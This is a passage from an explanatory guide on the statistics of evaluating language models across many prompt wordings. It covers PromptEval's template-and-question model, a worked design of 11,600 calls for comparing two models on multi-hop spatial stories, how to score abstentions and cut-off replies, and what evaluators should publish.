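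On HellaSwag, randomising the prompt for each question reduced the average correlation between questions in the same run from 0.46 to 0.12. With this method, Li, Wu and colleagues needed about three runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 when they varied one feature between runs and kept it fixed within each run. Part of that reduction came from varying several features instead of one, which lowered the number of runs needed even when the features changed only between runs.

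They also estimated how often the prompt settings would reverse the ranking of two models. From their figures for four open models on BIG-bench Hard, a model that is truly 10 points better would score lower in roughly 25% of runs with fixed settings and 19% with randomised ones. This assumes, as they do, that the effects are normally distributed. Randomisation helps, but one run is still not enough to compare models of similar ability.

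Assigning each question one instruction at random can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. With ten instructions, it takes a tenth as many model calls as running all ten on every question, but both approaches average over the same ten instructions. Both models should get the same instruction for each question, so that the effects they share still cancel in the comparison.

If a randomised test uses each instruction with only 20 questions, the evaluator can't tell whether a low score for one instruction is due to chance. Evaluators who want to identify the best or worst prompt therefore need another method.

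### Estimating the whole range from a few answers

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the score for every prompt template without running every template on every question. Their method, PromptEval, treats each template and each question as having a fixed effect:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ measures how well template i works for the model, and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. If θ is 0.5 and β is −0.5, the probability of a correct answer is 0.73.

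Suppose an evaluator has 100 templates and 1,000 questions, which make 100,000 pairs, and a budget of 2,000 calls. The evaluator picks pairs so that each template gets 20 questions and each question gets two templates, then finds the values of θ and β that best fit the 2,000 answers. Information about the templates, such as a numerical summary of their wording, can improve the fit when the answers are this sparse. The fitted formula predicts the 98,000 missing answers.

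Suppose one template gets 14 of its 20 questions right, and the formula predicts 62% on the other 980. Its estimated score is

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.62 = 0.622

The raw score of 70% would have a standard error of 10 points. Even if all 100 templates were equally good, the best and worst raw scores would differ by about 50 points, so an evaluator who relied on them would wrongly conclude that the choice of template had a large effect.

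On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the range of scores over 100 templates using only as many model calls as running two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reporting the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced one might get. These interpretations hold only if the templates resemble what experts and beginners actually write.

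The formula also assumes that a better template is better for every question. Sadrieh's data show that this is often untrue, though some of the differences would average out in a template's overall score. For spatial stories, the evaluator could fit the formula separately for each hop count, in case a wording helps with short stories and hurts with long ones.

Evaluators don't need PromptEval to compare two average scores. If every template is used with the same number of questions, and every question with the same number of templates, the plain average of the answers' scores is already an unbiased estimate. PromptEval is useful for estimating the lowest and highest scores across templates.

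### Is an average over odd prompts worth anything?

One objection to averaging scores across prompts is that nobody uses most of them. A user writes one prompt, or a company tunes one, and a model's average over ten others doesn't show how it performs in either case. If some of the ten are clumsy, the average also penalises a model for failing on prompts no user would write.

A comparison of reasoning ability should leave out clumsy prompts, such as the *Brittlebench* questions with five quotation marks at each end, because they test robustness to junk. Evaluators can instead average scores over instructions that a careful person might have written. The earlier sections show that the choice among such instructions can still change the gap between two models.

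A score from a single prompt reflects real use no better than an average over several prompts. Few people ask a chatbot about 26 lettered objects in shuffled sentences, and those who did would not all use the evaluator's wording. Li, Wu and colleagues similarly argue against reporting only the best or worst prompt, because real prompts are varied and spontaneous. The average estimates how the models would compare on another prompt of the same kind, which is what readers usually assume a benchmark score measures.

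The choice of prompts still affects the result. An evaluator who writes nine answer-only prompts and one that asks for reasoning will favour models that reason without being asked. Publishing the score for each prompt lets readers calculate an average that fits their own use. Users who get a useless reply will often reword the question, so a very low score with one prompt may overstate the harm to them.

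*DSPy* (2023), which introduced the software that Aali and colleagues used, argues more generally that asking how models compare on a benchmark is too vague, and that evaluators should ask how they compare when run with a stated program and a stated way of tuning it. Evaluators who report an average should likewise state which set of prompts it covers.

### A protocol for a generated spatial benchmark

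Evaluators should first check the sentence patterns. A logic solver can help, but if it takes each sentence's meaning from the generator's own records, it will repeat the generator's mistakes. Someone should instead read each pattern without seeing the direction the generator assigns to it, and write down the relation it states. The solver can then answer every question from these readings, and any disagreement with the answer key will point to a faulty pattern or a misreading. One person could read all of StepGame's patterns in a day. The demonstrations need the same check, including their intermediate steps, because several of the studies described earlier printed demonstrations that contained mistakes.

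The evaluator then writes about ten instructions. A language model can draft them, but a person should check each one. When Mizrahi and colleagues had people check about 5,000 machine-written versions of instructions, 10% of those for LMENTRY and 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard were invalid. All ten should contain the same information: the allowed directions, the answer format, and a statement that every story has exactly one answer. They can differ in phrasing, layout and order.

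Evaluators should run each instruction both with and without demonstrations. This factorial design lets them measure the effects of the instruction and the demonstrations separately. *PROMPT* (Hu, Sandhu and Wasif, 2026) proposes the same design for medical prompts, with fixed test cases and scorers who don't know which prompt produced a reply. For spatial questions, the demonstrations should include the reasoning steps, since showing only answers can stop a model from reasoning. Using a different set of demonstrations with each instruction prevents one unlucky set from affecting the whole result.

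The output limit has to leave the model room to reason. *SpatialScore* (2025), a test of spatial questions about images, allowed most models 512 tokens and reasoning models 2,048. Even the higher limit would have cut off many of o4-mini's replies to DecompSR's ten-hop stories. Evaluators can run a small pilot to see how long the replies are, then set one generous limit for every model and count the replies that reach it.

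The pilot is also the time to correct the extraction rule. The International Network recommends starting with small runs and reading the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. It also suggests comparing early results with published scores, because a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with a faulty chat template.

Before the main test, the evaluator should write down the prompts, the number of questions, the scoring rule and the planned comparison. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends registering this plan in advance and recording any later changes with the reasons for them. This makes it harder to try several prompts and report only the one with the most striking result.

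### Two models and 11,600 calls

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on stories with 2, 4, 6 and 10 hops, using 200 questions for each hop count and ten instructions, each with and without demonstrations. Running every combination three times would take 800 questions × 10 instructions × 2 conditions × 3 runs × 2 models = 96,000 calls.

The evaluator divides the 200 questions at each hop count into ten groups of 20 and gives each group a different instruction in the first run. In each of the next two runs, the evaluator moves every instruction to the next group, so each question is tested with three instructions and each instruction is used on 60 questions per hop count. Both models get the same combinations of questions and instructions.

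| Stage | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, on separate questions | 40 questions × 10 instructions × 2 conditions × 2 models | 1,600 |
| Main test | 800 questions × 3 runs × 2 conditions × 2 models | 9,600 |
| Exact repeats | 100 questions × 2 conditions × 2 models | 400 |
| Total | | 11,600 |

Running the same prompt twice shows how much a model's answers vary between runs. If 8% of answers change between right and wrong on an exact repeat and 15% change when the instruction is reworded, about half of the apparent effect of wording is ordinary variation between runs.

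With the figures from the last example in the previous section, the gap between the two models in each condition would have a standard error of at most about 2.7 points, so a gap of 5 or 6 points would be convincing. If the evaluator used the same number of calls on a single instruction, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the gap would have to reach 14 points to be convincing.

These figures are for all four hop counts together. The result for ten-hop stories alone would be less precise because it rests on 200 questions. For the full analysis, the evaluator can fit a mixed model, a regression that jointly estimates the variation between questions, prompts and runs. NIST tried this type of regression on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, including BIG-bench Hard, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

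The replies then need sorting. The table shows invented results for the 600 replies that each model gives to ten-hop questions with demonstrations.

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 330 | 300 |
| Wrong direction | 240 | 120 |
| "Cannot tell" | 12 | 150 |
| Cut off by the output limit | 6 | 24 |
| Unreadable for another reason | 12 | 6 |

Model A scores 55% and Model B scores 50%, but when they name a direction, Model A is right 58% of the time and Model B 71%. The main score should count "cannot tell" as wrong, because every story has an answer and the instructions say so. The report should also explain that Model B scores lower mostly because it abstains, which a different instruction might change. The 71% would not be a fair main score, since Model B may abstain on the hardest questions. If a large share of replies had been cut off, evaluators should have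 raised the limit and rerun those questions for both models.

### What to publish

A reader who wants to check the comparison needs more than the two scores and a sample prompt.

| What to publish | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, with system message, demonstrations and layout | Whether an instruction is ambiguous or a demonstration is wrong |
| Model version, provider, dates, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit | Whether the models ran under comparable conditions |
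| The generator's code, sentence patterns and random seeds | Whether the answer key is right |
| Every raw reply, with the extraction code or the judge's prompt and verdicts | Whether the marking missed correct answers |
| The score for each prompt, and the number of replies of each type | Whether the result depends on a few prompts or on abstentions |
| Every prompt tried and dropped, and the calls spent on tuning each model | Whether the search favoured one model |

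Evaluators should use a fixed version of each model, because a provider may update a model during the test. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends this. It also recommends sending each question in a fresh session so that earlier questions can't influence later answers.

If evaluators add only one thing to the usual table of scores, it should be the models' raw replies. Other researchers can then apply a better extraction rule or count the abstentions without rerunning the test. Kurt could re-mark the Last Letter answers only because Tam and colleagues had saved the replies. Nobody can do the same for GPT-4o's zero-shot answers on DecompSR until someone publishes them.
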